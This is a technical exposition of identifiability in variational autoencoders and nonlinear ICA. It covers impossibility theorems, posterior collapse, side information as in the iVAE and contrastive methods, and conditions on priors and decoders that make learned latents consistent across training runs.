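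One of them is the arbitrary invertible map from the table of classes, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Each point stays at the same distance from the origin and the map preserves areas, so it leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged. Suppose the angle is 90 degrees at distance 1 and 180 degrees at distance 2. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are 1 apart, move to (0, 1) and (−2, 0), which are 2.24 apart. Two equally good VAEs can therefore differ even in which images they place close together.

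Replacing the Gaussian prior doesn't solve the problem, as it does for linear models. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and showed how to construct whole families of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying idea to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed variables it computes

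$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

which is the rank of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$.

Paediatric growth charts work the same way. Let $x_1$ be a child's age and $x_2$ the child's height. Then $g$ is the percentile of the child's height among children of the same age. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every age, so age and percentile are independent, and together they determine height. They are therefore a valid pair of independent components for the data, but so are height and the percentile of the child's age among children of the same height. If independence is the only requirement, any observed variable can count as an independent component, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd.

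The starting variables do not need to be observed ones either. Any smooth function of age and height, such as their difference in suitable units, can serve as the first component if a second variable makes the description invertible. Each component can then be transformed to have whatever distribution the prior requires. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction yields independent components even if the true sources were dependent. They conclude that no fixed prior is sufficient for identifiability when the observations are independent draws from a single distribution. This argument does not apply to time series, because the order of the observations carries extra information.

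### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about disentanglement, the goal of giving each factor of variation its own latent dimension. Suppose there are at least two latents, they are independent, and they have a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ with two properties:

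- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- Almost everywhere, changing any one dimension of $z$ changes every dimension of $f(z)$.

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly. $F_i$ denotes the cumulative distribution function of latent $i$, which gives the probability that the latent is at most a given value, and $\Phi$ denotes the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

1. Apply $F_i$ to each latent, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
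2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$, which makes each latent a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries. The latents remain independent standard Gaussians, but each one now mixes all the old ones.
4. Apply $\Phi$ and then $F_i^{-1}$, which restores the original distributions.

In one line, with $F$ and $\Phi$ acting on each dimension separately,

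$$f = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ A \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F.$$

Here is the map at work on two images whose latents are uniform between 0 and 1, with the 45-degree rotation from the squares as $A$:

| | Original latents | As Gaussians | After rotation | New latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image 1** | (0.90, 0.50) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| **Image 2** | (0.90, 0.90) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

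The images differ in only one of the original latents but in both of the new ones. A decoder that first applies $f^{-1}$ produces the same images from the new latents. A representation that is perfectly disentangled for the original model is completely entangled for the new one. A method has access only to the images, which have the same distribution under both models, so it must fail for at least one of them.

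### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. If the decoder can't compute the original decoding function composed with $f^{-1}$, the alternative solution isn't available. But only some restrictions on the decoder make the latent dimensions identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues prove that ICA is identifiable under mild conditions if the mixing function preserves angles, but not if it only preserves volume.

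The training objective may also favor one of two models that fit the data equally well. The theorem is about the distribution of the data, whereas a VAE maximizes the evidence lower bound, which also depends on the encoder. The encoder outputs a Gaussian with no correlations between dimensions. If position and size are uncorrelated in the exact distribution of the latents given an image, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, then rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives the two dimensions a correlation of −0.92. The encoder can't represent this correlation, so even at its best setting the objective is about 0.96 nats lower for the rotated model than for the unrotated one.

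In the edge example, however, noise of equal variance on both edges makes position and half-width equally uncertain. The distribution then has no correlation after any rotation, so all angles score equally well. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies showing that VAE training favours decoders in which different latents change the image in orthogonal directions.

Locatello and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice. They argue that success requires inductive biases in both the model and the dataset: the model must favour a specific set of solutions, and the dataset must be such that these solutions match the true factors. Run-to-run consistency needs only the model's bias, but that bias may be too weak to overcome the effect of the seed. In their experiments, the seed substantially affected disentanglement scores.

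### Combining the limits set by the decoder and the prior

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) describes all these ambiguities in a common form. If a model could learn either of two decoders, $f_a$ and $f_b$, the map $f_b^{-1} \circ f_a$ connects the two latent spaces. It decodes a latent vector with $f_a$ and then inverts $f_b$ to get the second model's latent vector for the same observation. The two models produce the same data distribution exactly when this map also turns the first model's prior into the second's. The ambiguities of a model are therefore the maps that its decoders and its priors both allow.

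| Model | Maps the decoders allow | Maps the priors allow | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Invertible linear maps | Maps that preserve the standard Gaussian | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA | Invertible linear maps | Maps between sets of independent, non-Gaussian latents | Reordering and rescaling |
| Unrestricted smooth, invertible decoder with a fixed prior | All smooth invertible maps | Maps that preserve the prior | All smooth invertible maps that preserve the prior |

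Factor analysis and linear ICA have the same equation, but the scale of a latent is ambiguous only in ICA. Factor analysis fixes the prior variance of each latent at 1, so a latent can't be doubled. ICA learns each latent's distribution from the data, so a latent can be doubled if its distribution widens to match.

The result assumes that different latent vectors always decode to different outputs, that all decoders in the class have the same range, and that the noise does not hide differences between them. The usual additive Gaussian noise meets the last condition, but most models of discrete data do not.

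Xi and Bloem-Reddy then consider how an ambiguity affects someone who uses the model. If two laboratories train equally good models and decode the same latent vector $c$, they generally get different images, because $c$ has no meaning outside a particular model. The results can differ even if both laboratories start from the same image. A popular way to demonstrate disentanglement is to encode an image, change one latent dimension and watch how the decoded image changes. For the squares, changing the first dimension moves the whole square in run A but only its left edge in run B. Two models are guaranteed to give the same result for every image, dimension and step size only if the map between their latent spaces shifts every point by the same vector.

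Some other uses tolerate more ambiguity. Applying a separate invertible function to each latent can't create or remove dependence between that latent and an observed variable, so researchers can still test whether the two are independent.

### Posterior collapse

A VAE can also fit the data well while some or all of its latents carry no information. In this situation, called posterior collapse, the distribution of the latent given the data, $p(z|x)$, equals the prior $p(z)$. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that a latent collapses if and only if it is non-identifiable, meaning that the probability of the data, $p(x|z)$, is the same for every value of $z$. Researchers have often blamed collapse instead on flexible neural networks or on the approximations in VAE training. The paper's definition of non-identifiability applies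 to a single fitted model, whereas identifiability of a representation compares all optimal models.

By Bayes' rule, $p(z|x)$ is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)$, so the posterior equals the prior if and only if $p(x|z)$ doesn't depend on $z$.

Their main example shows how this produces disagreement between optimal solutions. The data are 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. The model first chooses one of two components with equal probability, then draws a vector from that component's Gaussian, and finally passes the vector through a flexible decoder. At least two solutions reach the maximum likelihood:

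- Each component corresponds to one of the true clusters, so knowing a point tells us which component produced it.
- Both components are the same standard Gaussian, and the decoder bends it into both clusters at once. Every point then has a 50% chance of having come from either component.

A run that ends at one of these solutions has learned to sort the points, while a run that ends at the other has a useless component label. The difference is more severe than a rotation, because no invertible map can turn a constant into an informative variable. (Xi and Bloem-Reddy's result excludes this case by requiring different latents to decode to different outputs.)

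Collapse isn't always a failure. When Wang and colleagues fit the same model to data with a single cluster, one optimal solution matches both components to that cluster. The component label then carries no information because there are no separate clusters to distinguish. They also show that collapse can occur in classical models with exact inference, so neural networks can't be the whole explanation. To prevent collapse, they propose a decoder that always gives different outputs for different latents.

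In practice, collapse is usually approximate, so the encoder mean of a collapsed dimension still varies slightly. MCC rescales every dimension, which can magnify these variations and make runs appear to disagree. For one of their disentanglement scores, Locatello and colleagues leave out dimensions whose variance is below 0.05. It makes sense to do the same for MCC and to report how many dimensions each run left unused.

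### Linear autoencoders agree on a subspace

In a linear autoencoder, which has neither a prior nor a noise model, the loss alone does not determine the latent dimensions. The model encodes $x$ as $Ex$ and reconstructs it as $WEx$, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the reconstruction, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

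*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, all optimal solutions for one training sample keep the same subspace of the data and can differ only in their axes within it. This subspace is the one that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. PCA also fixes the axes by ordering them by variance, but the autoencoder's loss contains no such rule. A claim about which variation the autoencoder retains can therefore still hold after retraining on the same sample, but the loss doesn't guarantee that a claim about latent dimension 2 will.

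Distances can change as well, because $V$ may stretch some directions more than others. Shi and colleagues show that the initial weights determine the amount of stretching. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the matrix $EE^\top - W^\top W$ keeps its initial value throughout training.

With one input and one latent, the weights are two numbers, $e$ and $w$. Perfect reconstruction requires $we = 1$, and training keeps $e^2 - w^2$ constant. A run that starts at $e = 1.5$ and $w = 0$ ends with $e = 1.62$. A run that starts at $e = 0$ and $w = 1.5$ ends with $e = 0.62$. Both runs reconstruct the data perfectly, but the first run's latent is 2.6 times as spread out as the second's. This is only a change of scale, but with several latents, different directions can stretch by different amounts, so which inputs are close together may differ between runs. More data doesn't remove this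 difference, because it comes from the starting weights.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives all optimal solutions the same distances, as does tying the weights (setting $W = E^\top$). Neither method fixes the axes, because a rotation preserves both the distances and the sizes of the weight matrices. Shi and colleagues confirmed their main predictions on linear autoencoders, but several of those predictions failed on trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions.

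### Local optima

In all the cases so far, the competing solutions fit the data equally well. Training can also end at a local optimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss even though a better solution exists. Suppose the data form three clusters and a model has three Gaussian components. One run assigns a component to each cluster. In another, two components share one cluster and the third covers the other two clusters. The second run has a lower likelihood, and no renumbering or rotation turns it into the first.

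Posterior collapse can result from non-identifiability or from local optima. Wang and colleagues give the first explanation, but they cite earlier work that attributes part of the collapse to local optima in VAE training. They also cite a proof that probabilistic PCA, a linear Gaussian model, has bad local optima that can lead to collapse even without the VAE's approximations.

Comparing losses on held-out data helps to tell the causes apart. If one run is clearly worse, it has not reached the optimum, and its different latents are weak evidence about identifiability. Equal losses are less informative, because two local optima can have the same loss by coincidence. A more direct test is to rotate the latents of a single trained model, adjust the encoder and decoder to compensate, and recompute the full training objective. If the objective is the same at every angle, the axes are arbitrary.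 Keeping the run with the best loss out of several can help to avoid poor local optima, but it can't choose among solutions with exactly equal losses.

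## Fixing the representation with side information

A VAE's latents are ambiguous because many maps leave its prior unchanged, and a flexible decoder can undo any of these maps. If the model has several priors, a map has to leave all of them unchanged, and far fewer maps do. Determining which prior applies to each data point requires side information, an extra variable $u$ recorded for every point, such as a class label, a time index or an experimental condition. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this approach the "dominant device" for making nonlinear ICA identifiable.

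### Why a rotation cannot fit every batch

Suppose the white squares come in three batches, and $u$ is the batch number. Within each batch, position $a$ and size $b$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0, but their variances differ between batches. The last column gives the correlation between $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, the two latents after the usual 45-degree rotation.

| Batch | Variance of $a$ | Variance of $b$ | Correlation after rotation |
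|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |

The rotated latents fit batch 0 perfectly, but they are correlated in batches 1 and 2, so they violate the requirement that latents be independent within every batch. The same is true of rotation by any other angle, except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the latents or flip their signs.

The variances have to change by different factors. If both were four times as large in batch 1, the rotated latents would still be uncorrelated there. Differences in the means alone don't rule out the rotation either. Rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance moves their means but leaves them independent, so the model can learn the rotated means.

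If the map between two solutions has to be linear, batches 0 and 1 are enough to rule out the rotation. Two batches may not rule out a nonlinear map. For example, suppose three latents have variances (1, 1, 1) in one batch and (1, 2, 3) in the other. The first density is constant on spheres and the second on ellipsoids. These surfaces meet in curves, and moving every point along its curve at a suitable speed mixes all three latents without changing either distribution. A nonlinear decoder can undo this movement, so both solutions fit the data.

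### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built this idea into a VAE and proved when it works. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) has a prior that depends on $u$. For $d$ latents, it is

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

Each factor is an exponential-family distribution, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The sufficient statistics $T_{ij}$ describe which features of latent $i$ can vary with $u$. The weights $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ come from a neural network or a lookup table. $Q_i$ is a fixed base function, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian has $k = 2$ statistics, $z$ and $z^2$, with weights $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. If its mean is always 0, as in the batches above, only $z^2$ remains and $k = 1$.

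The product form makes the latents independent for any given $u$. They may still be dependent across the whole dataset.

The decoder produces

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$, and $f$ is injective, which means that different latent vectors always give different noiseless outputs. The decoder doesn't receive $u$, so $u$ can affect the data only through the latents. Otherwise the decoder could undo a different rotation in each batch, and the ambiguity would return. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, mention an earlier model of handwritten digits that did feed the condition into the network. It learned meaningful variables, but they were rotated away from the axes.

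Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over pairs of $x$ and $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,u)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,u)\,\|\,p(z|u)\big)$$

This is the plain VAE's objective, except that the encoder and the prior both receive $u$. It is a lower bound on $\log p(x|u)$.

### The theorem

Take two settings of the model, $(f, T, \lambda)$ and $(\tilde f, \tilde T, \tilde\lambda)$, that give the same distribution $p(x|u)$ for every $u$. Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the latent vectors they assign to the same noiseless observation. The original paper has four conditions:

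1. The characteristic function of the noise (the Fourier transform of its density) is zero at most on a set of zero volume. For Gaussian noise it is never zero.
2. The decoding function $f$ is injective.
3. The statistics $T_{ij}$ are differentiable almost everywhere, and the $k$ statistics of each latent are linearly independent on every set of positive volume.
4. There are $kd + 1$ distinct values $u_0, \dots, u_{kd}$ for which the $kd \times kd$ matrix $L = \big(\lambda(u_1) - \lambda(u_0), \;\dots,\; \lambda(u_{kd}) - \lambda(u_0)\big)$ is invertible.

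(The restatement by Willetts and Paige has misprints in the last two: it sets the derivatives of the statistics to zero and lists one value of $u$ too many.)

If these conditions hold, there are an invertible matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ such that

$$T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c,$$

where $T(z)$ lists all $kd$ statistics. This is an affine relation between the statistics, so it can still mix latents. Ruling out the mixing takes further conditions. For $k \ge 2$, the statistics must be twice differentiable and $f$ must have all its second-order cross derivatives. For $k = 1$, the partial derivatives of $f$ must be continuous and the statistics must not be monotonic, meaning always rising or always falling. The statistic $z^2$ qualifies. The statistic $z$ does not, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that Gaussians whose means alone depend on $u$ keep the rotation.

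Under these conditions, each latent of one solution is a function of a single latent of the other. Sorrenson and colleagues show that for Gaussians with $k = 2$, this function is just a change of scale and offset. The two statistics, $z$ and $z^2$, must both be quadratic functions of the matching $\tilde z$, so $z$ cannot contain a $\tilde z^2$ term, because $z^2$ would then contain a fourth power. The two solutions therefore match up to permutation, sign, scale and offset, which are exactly the differences the MCC ignores.

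The theorem gives statistical identifiability when the second setting is another run, and structural identifiability when it is the process that generated the data. Structural identifiability also requires that the data came from a model of this form.

### How the proof works

1. *Remove the noise.* The distribution of $x$ is the noiseless distribution convolved with the noise. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product, and both sides contain the same noise factor. Dividing by it, which condition 1 permits, shows that the two noiseless distributions are equal.
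2. *Subtract log-densities.* The log-density of an observation has terms that depend only on $x$, terms that depend only on $u$, and the sum of the products $T_{ij}(z_i)\lambda_{ij}(u)$. Subtracting its value at $u_0$ from its value at $u_l$ removes everything that depends only on $x$, including the decoder's stretching of space. What remains, for each $l$, is
$$T(z)^\top\big[\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)\big] = \tilde T(\tilde z)^\top\big[\tilde\lambda(u_l) - \tilde\lambda(u_0)\big] + b_l.$$
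3. *Invert the matrix.* Stacking the $kd$ equations gives $L^\top T(z) = \tilde L^\top \tilde T(\tilde z) + b$. Multiplying by the inverse of $L^\top$ gives the affine relation, with $A = (L^\top)^{-1}\tilde L^\top$. Condition 3 then ensures that $A$ is invertible.
4. *Reduce the relation to a permutation.* For $k \ge 2$, differentiate both sides with respect to two different latents $z_s$ and $z_t$. Each entry of $T(z)$ depends on only one latent, so the left side becomes zero. With $A$ invertible, the right side can be zero only if no $\tilde z_i$ responds to both $z_s$ and $z_t$.

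The three batches of squares show the case $k = 1$. Going from batch 0 to batch 1 changes the log-density by $\tfrac{3}{8}a^2$ plus a constant, and going from batch 0 to batch 2 changes it by $\tfrac{3}{8}b^2$ plus a constant. So $L$ is $\tfrac{3}{8}$ times the identity matrix, which is invertible, and any other solution with zero-mean Gaussian latents $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ must satisfy

$$a^2 = A_{11}\tilde a^2 + A_{12}\tilde b^2 + c.$$

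The left side is never negative, so neither coefficient can be negative. The left side reaches its minimum along the whole line $a = 0$. If both coefficients were positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at the point $\tilde a = \tilde b = 0$, and an invertible map can't send a line to a point. One coefficient must therefore be zero, and $a$ is a rescaled copy of $\tilde a$ or $\tilde b$, possibly with its sign flipped.

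### Counting the values of $u$

The matrix $L$ needs $kd$ columns, and each column compares one value of $u$ with $u_0$. That makes $kd + 1$ values:

| Latents | Values of $u$ if only variances change ($k = 1$) | Values of $u$ if means and variances change ($k = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 50 | 51 | 101 |
| 200 | 201 | 401 |

Ten class labels are thus enough for at most four Gaussian latents with $k = 2$. Willetts and Paige trained iVAEs with $k = 2$ on three image datasets with ten classes each, using the class label as $u$. Their models had 50, 90 or 200 latents, for which the theorem requires 101, 181 or 401 labels. They found that models without side information were about as consistent as iVAEs, but neither kind of model had the guarantee, so the result is not evidence against the theorem.

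With ten labels, step 2 of the proof yields only nine equations. By Bayes' rule, the nine log-density differences are the log-odds of each class against the first, up to a constant, so they contain no information beyond a perfect classifier's output. For 50 latents, they fix nine weighted sums of the 100 statistics. The proof doesn't determine how the latents encode everything else, such as the part of a digit's slant that doesn't help distinguish the classes.

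Having many labels doesn't guarantee that $L$ is invertible. If $u$ records which of 200 cameras took each picture, and the camera affects only brightness, then the rows of $L$ for all other latents are zero and $L$ isn't invertible. Khemakhem and colleagues note that weights $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ drawn at random and independently almost surely make $L$ invertible, but the weights for real labels may not be random and independent.

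When the side information takes enough distinct values, the iVAE works well on simulated data. In one example, ten sources changed variance across 40 time segments, where 11 would have been enough. The correlations between the iVAE's latents and the true sources ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 and averaged 0.95. For a plain VAE, they ranged from 0.34 to 0.86 and averaged 0.58. A random rotation of ten latents would average at most 0.61, so the plain VAE did no better than arbitrary axes would.

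This count is sufficient, but models sometimes succeed with fewer classes. Sorrenson and colleagues replaced the VAE with GIN, an invertible network that preserves volume, and tested it on artificial data with two informative latents and eight dimensions of noise. GIN recovered the two latents and separated them from the noise with the five classes the theorem requires, and it did essentially as well with three. On 240,000 images of handwritten digits, with the ten digit labels as $u$, they found 22 latents that encode the shape of the digit, including its slant and width, although the theorem would require 45 labels for that many latents. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because handwriting has no known true factors to check the latents against.

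### Contrastive learning and energy-based models

A classifier can learn the log-density differences in step 2 directly, and this was the earlier route to identifiability. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and train a network to guess which segment a single data point came from. If the segments are equally long, an optimal classifier satisfies

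$$w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau = \log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer and $p_\tau$ is the density in segment $\tau$. Suppose the sources are independent and each has one statistic $q(s_i)$ whose weight varies between segments. The right side is then a weighted sum of the $q(s_i)$ plus a constant. If the weights vary independently enough, $h(x)$ must equal the $q(s_i)$ up to an affine map, and linear ICA can remove the remaining mixing.

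In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) extended this to any kind of $u$. Their network learns to tell true pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled. The main theorem covers distributions outside the exponential family and needs $2d + 1$ values of $u$ with sufficiently diverse effects. They describe this requirement as the only assumption that isn't weak or natural.

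Contrastive training can fail where the iVAE succeeds if the segments are too easy to tell apart. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data in which the mean of one observed variable shifted so much between segments that this variable alone was enough to identify the segment. The classifier became accurate without learning to unmix the data, so it failed to recover the sources. The iVAE, which has to model the whole distribution, recovered them.

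ICE-BeeM, the energy-based model of Khemakhem and colleagues, makes no assumption about how the latents are distributed. It sets

$$p(x|u) = \frac{\exp\big(-f(x)^\top g(u)\big)}{Z(u)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are neural networks and $f(x)$ is now the representation. The proof again subtracts log-densities. If the derivative of $f$ has full rank and $d + 1$ values of $u$ give linearly independent differences in $g(u)$, then $f(x)$ is unique up to an affine map. There are two ways to get from there to a permutation. One is to make $f(x)$ take every non-negative value and no negative ones, since a rotation would push some points out of that region. The other is to add the squares of the features to the energy, which raises the requirement to $2d + 1$ values. A related result allows latents that depend on each other even for a given $u$, as long as $u$ modulates each of them separately.

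They trained the model from 20 random initialisations on each of three image datasets, using a version that ignored the labels as a baseline. The version with labels learned more consistent features, both when compared directly and after affine alignment. The theorem probably doesn't explain this. Two of the datasets have ten classes, so even the affine guarantee covers at most nine features for them, but the aligned comparison used 20.

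### From the theorem to a trained iVAE

The iVAE paper also shows that an iVAE learns the true parameters, up to the ambiguity in the theorem, if it has infinite data, training reaches a global maximum, and the encoder can express the exact distribution of $z$ given $x$ and $u$.

The requirement on the encoder often fails, because the usual encoder outputs an uncorrelated Gaussian, and with a nonlinear decoder the exact posterior over the latents rarely has that form. Runs may then agree because training leads them all to latents that suit the encoder, rather than because the theorem guarantees agreement.

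As for infinite data, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither the contrastive theory nor the iVAE's gives guidance on how many samples are enough. Sorrenson and colleagues found that with too few samples and classes that barely overlapped in the latent space, GIN tended to split one true latent into two or more, apparently because it couldn't match the same variable across classes. More samples fixed this if the gaps between classes were not too wide. Starting with too low a learning rate caused the same kind of splitting, because training got stuck in a poor local optimum.

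The theorem does not cover discrete data, such as words or binary pixels. The published version of the iVAE paper included them, but that part of the proof contained an error and the claim was later withdrawn. The paper's simulations suggest that an iVAE can recover the latents of discrete data too, but the theorem does not support that conclusion.

The learned representation can also depend on the choice of $u$. Suppose one laboratory labels a set of coloured shapes by shape and another labels it by colour. Each might get the same representation every time it retrains, but Willetts and Paige argue that the two laboratories shouldn't expect their representations to agree. The representations would agree if a single set of true factors met the conditions under both labellings, because both laboratories would then recover those factors.

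### Fewer groups, or weaker assumptions

Several recent results drop the assumption that the latents are independent for a given $u$, but they require more groups. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) allows dependent latents if the mixing is linear and each group rescales the latents differently. Its theorem requires $\binom{d+3}{4}$ groups, which is 5 for two latents, 70 for five and 715 for ten, though far fewer often suffice in practice. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) handles nonlinear mixing. It builds on a result that needed $2d + 1$ groups plus one for every direct dependence between latents, and it uses still more groups to recover the causal graph.

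Other results need fewer groups, either because each group is more informative or because they recover less. In *Beyond identifiability* (2026), each group comes from an intervention on some of the latents. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of $d$, even if nobody knows which latents each intervention changed, and the paper also gives finite-sample guarantees. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) needs just two sufficiently different groups, but it recovers only the causal graph among the variables, and its main result assumes Gaussian noise.

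Two groups can also be enough to recover the latents themselves if the data are continuous recordings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, consider latents that follow

$$dz = \mu(z)\,dt + G_u\,dW, \qquad x = f(z).$$

The drift $\mu(z)$ is the predictable part of the motion and is the same in both groups. $W$ is random noise, and the diagonal matrix $G_u$ sets how strongly it affects each latent in group $u$. The theorem requires that $f$ be invertible and that the ratio of a latent's noise variances in the two groups be different for every latent. The latents are then unique up to order, scale and offset, however many there are.

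Two groups suffice here because noise moves the latents much more than drift does over very short times. In an interval $\Delta t$, the noise contributes an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ and the drift an amount proportional to $\Delta t$. The recordings therefore reveal the covariance of the noise around every point of the latent space, not just one distribution per group. Close to any point, a smooth map between two solutions is almost linear, and two groups with different variance ratios rule out rotations for linear maps. The map must therefore reorder and rescale the latents at every point, and because it is smooth, it does so in the same way everywhere.

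In simulations with ten latents, the average MCC with the true latents was at least 0.98 when the ratios differed. It fell to between 0.55 and 0.60 with a single group or with two groups whose variances were proportional.

Wang and colleagues also tested consistency between runs on real data, from 16 accelerometer channels on the Hardanger Bridge, a long suspension bridge in Norway. They kept recordings with a mean wind speed of 4 to 6 metres per second and took the least turbulent fifth and the most turbulent fifth as the two groups. The idea is that turbulence changes the random forcing while the bridge itself behaves the same. They trained a model with five latents from ten seeds and compared all 45 pairs of runs:

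| Groups used in training | Mean MCC between runs |
|---|---|
| Low and high turbulence | 0.806 |
| One merged group | 0.660 |
| Two groups with shuffled labels | 0.601 |

The turbulence labels raised the score by 0.146 over the single group and by 0.205 over the shuffled labels. The shuffled control is more informative because it removes only the link to turbulence and keeps the rest of the training the same. A random rotation of five uncorrelated latents with equal variance would score at most 0.74 on average. The controls are therefore consistent with arbitrary axes, and the turbulence split scores somewhat higher than arbitrary axes would.

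A score of 0.806 is still far from the simulated results. The bridge model also violates the theorem's invertibility assumption, because a map from 16 channels to five latents can't be invertible. Side information made these runs more alike, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any one of the five latents will keep its meaning under a new seed.

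## Fixing the representation by restricting the prior or the decoder

Many datasets have no usable side information, and ten class labels are too few for most VAEs. The alternative is to restrict the decoder or the prior. Two equally good models can differ only by a map that both their decoders and their priors allow, so restricting either one leaves fewer possible maps.

### A Gaussian mixture and a piecewise affine decoder

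Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, proved that two choices already common in practice can be enough. Their model is

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon, \qquad p(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$ and has a known distribution. The prior is a mixture of $J$ Gaussian clusters with weights $\lambda_j$, means $\mu_j$ and covariances $\Sigma_j$. Nobody needs to know $J$ in advance, and the latents may depend on each other.

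The decoder $f$ must be piecewise affine, meaning that the latent space divides into regions and $f$ is affine within each one. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, compute such functions, as do networks of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead.

The guarantee also depends on how often the decoder sends different latent vectors to the same output:

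- *Weakly injective decoder.* In some patch of the output space, each output comes from a single latent vector, and outputs that come from infinitely many latent vectors have zero volume. The prior is then unique up to an affine map.
- *Continuous and injective decoder.* Different latent vectors always give different outputs. The decoder is then unique too, up to the same affine map.

Consistency between runs requires the second condition. Under the first, two runs can have the same prior but different decoders, so there may be no single affine map that takes each image's latent vector in one run to its latent vector in the other.

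If the decoder isn't even weakly injective, the prior isn't unique either. Suppose the decoder outputs $|z|$. A prior with three equally likely clusters of equal width centred at −2, −1 and 3 gives the same output distribution as one with clusters at −2, 1 and 3. The gaps between neighbouring centres are 1 and 4 in the first prior and 3 and 2 in the second, so no affine map turns one into the other.

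A leaky ReLU decoder is injective if no layer is narrower than the one before it and every weight matrix has full column rank, which random matrices of these shapes almost surely have. Plain ReLU decoders usually aren't injective, because replacing negative values with zero loses information. But if their widths meet similar conditions, almost every output comes from a single latent vector. The decoder is then unique up to an affine map that may differ between separate parts of the latent space.

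### Why a curved alternative doesn't fit

Suppose runs A and B produce the same data distribution. Take a small patch of outputs on which both decoders are affine and one-to-one. Affine maps turn Gaussians into Gaussians, so in each run the density of the noiseless outputs on this patch matches that of a Gaussian mixture. A Gaussian mixture's density on any patch determines it everywhere, so the two mixtures are identical. Each mixture is one run's prior after an affine map, so the two priors differ only by an affine map.

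The decoders could still differ. After undoing the affine map between the priors, let $T$ be the map that takes run A's latent vector for an output to run B's. $T$ is continuous and piecewise affine, and it leaves the prior unchanged. If $T$ is not affine, it has a fold, a flat boundary with a different affine formula on each side. Both formulas must preserve the whole mixture, and therefore volume, and they agree along the fold, so they can differ only if one side is a mirror image of the other. But then $T$ would send two latent vectors to the same point, which injectivity rules out.

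Both restrictions are necessary. If the decoder is unrestricted, any Gaussian mixture prior can produce the same data distribution as any other. If the prior is unrestricted, two unrelated injective decoders can produce the same data distribution, each with a different prior.

The plain VAE is the case $J = 1$. With a standard Gaussian prior and an injective piecewise affine decoder, its latent variables are determined up to rotations and reflections. A map that rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin also preserves the prior, but it bends straight lines, so a ReLU decoder can't undo it exactly.

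The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because that theorem allows arbitrary decoders. For Gaussian latents, their construction is a rotation, which is consistent with the guarantee. For other independent latents, the construction is curved, so the decoder that compensates for it is no longer piecewise affine.

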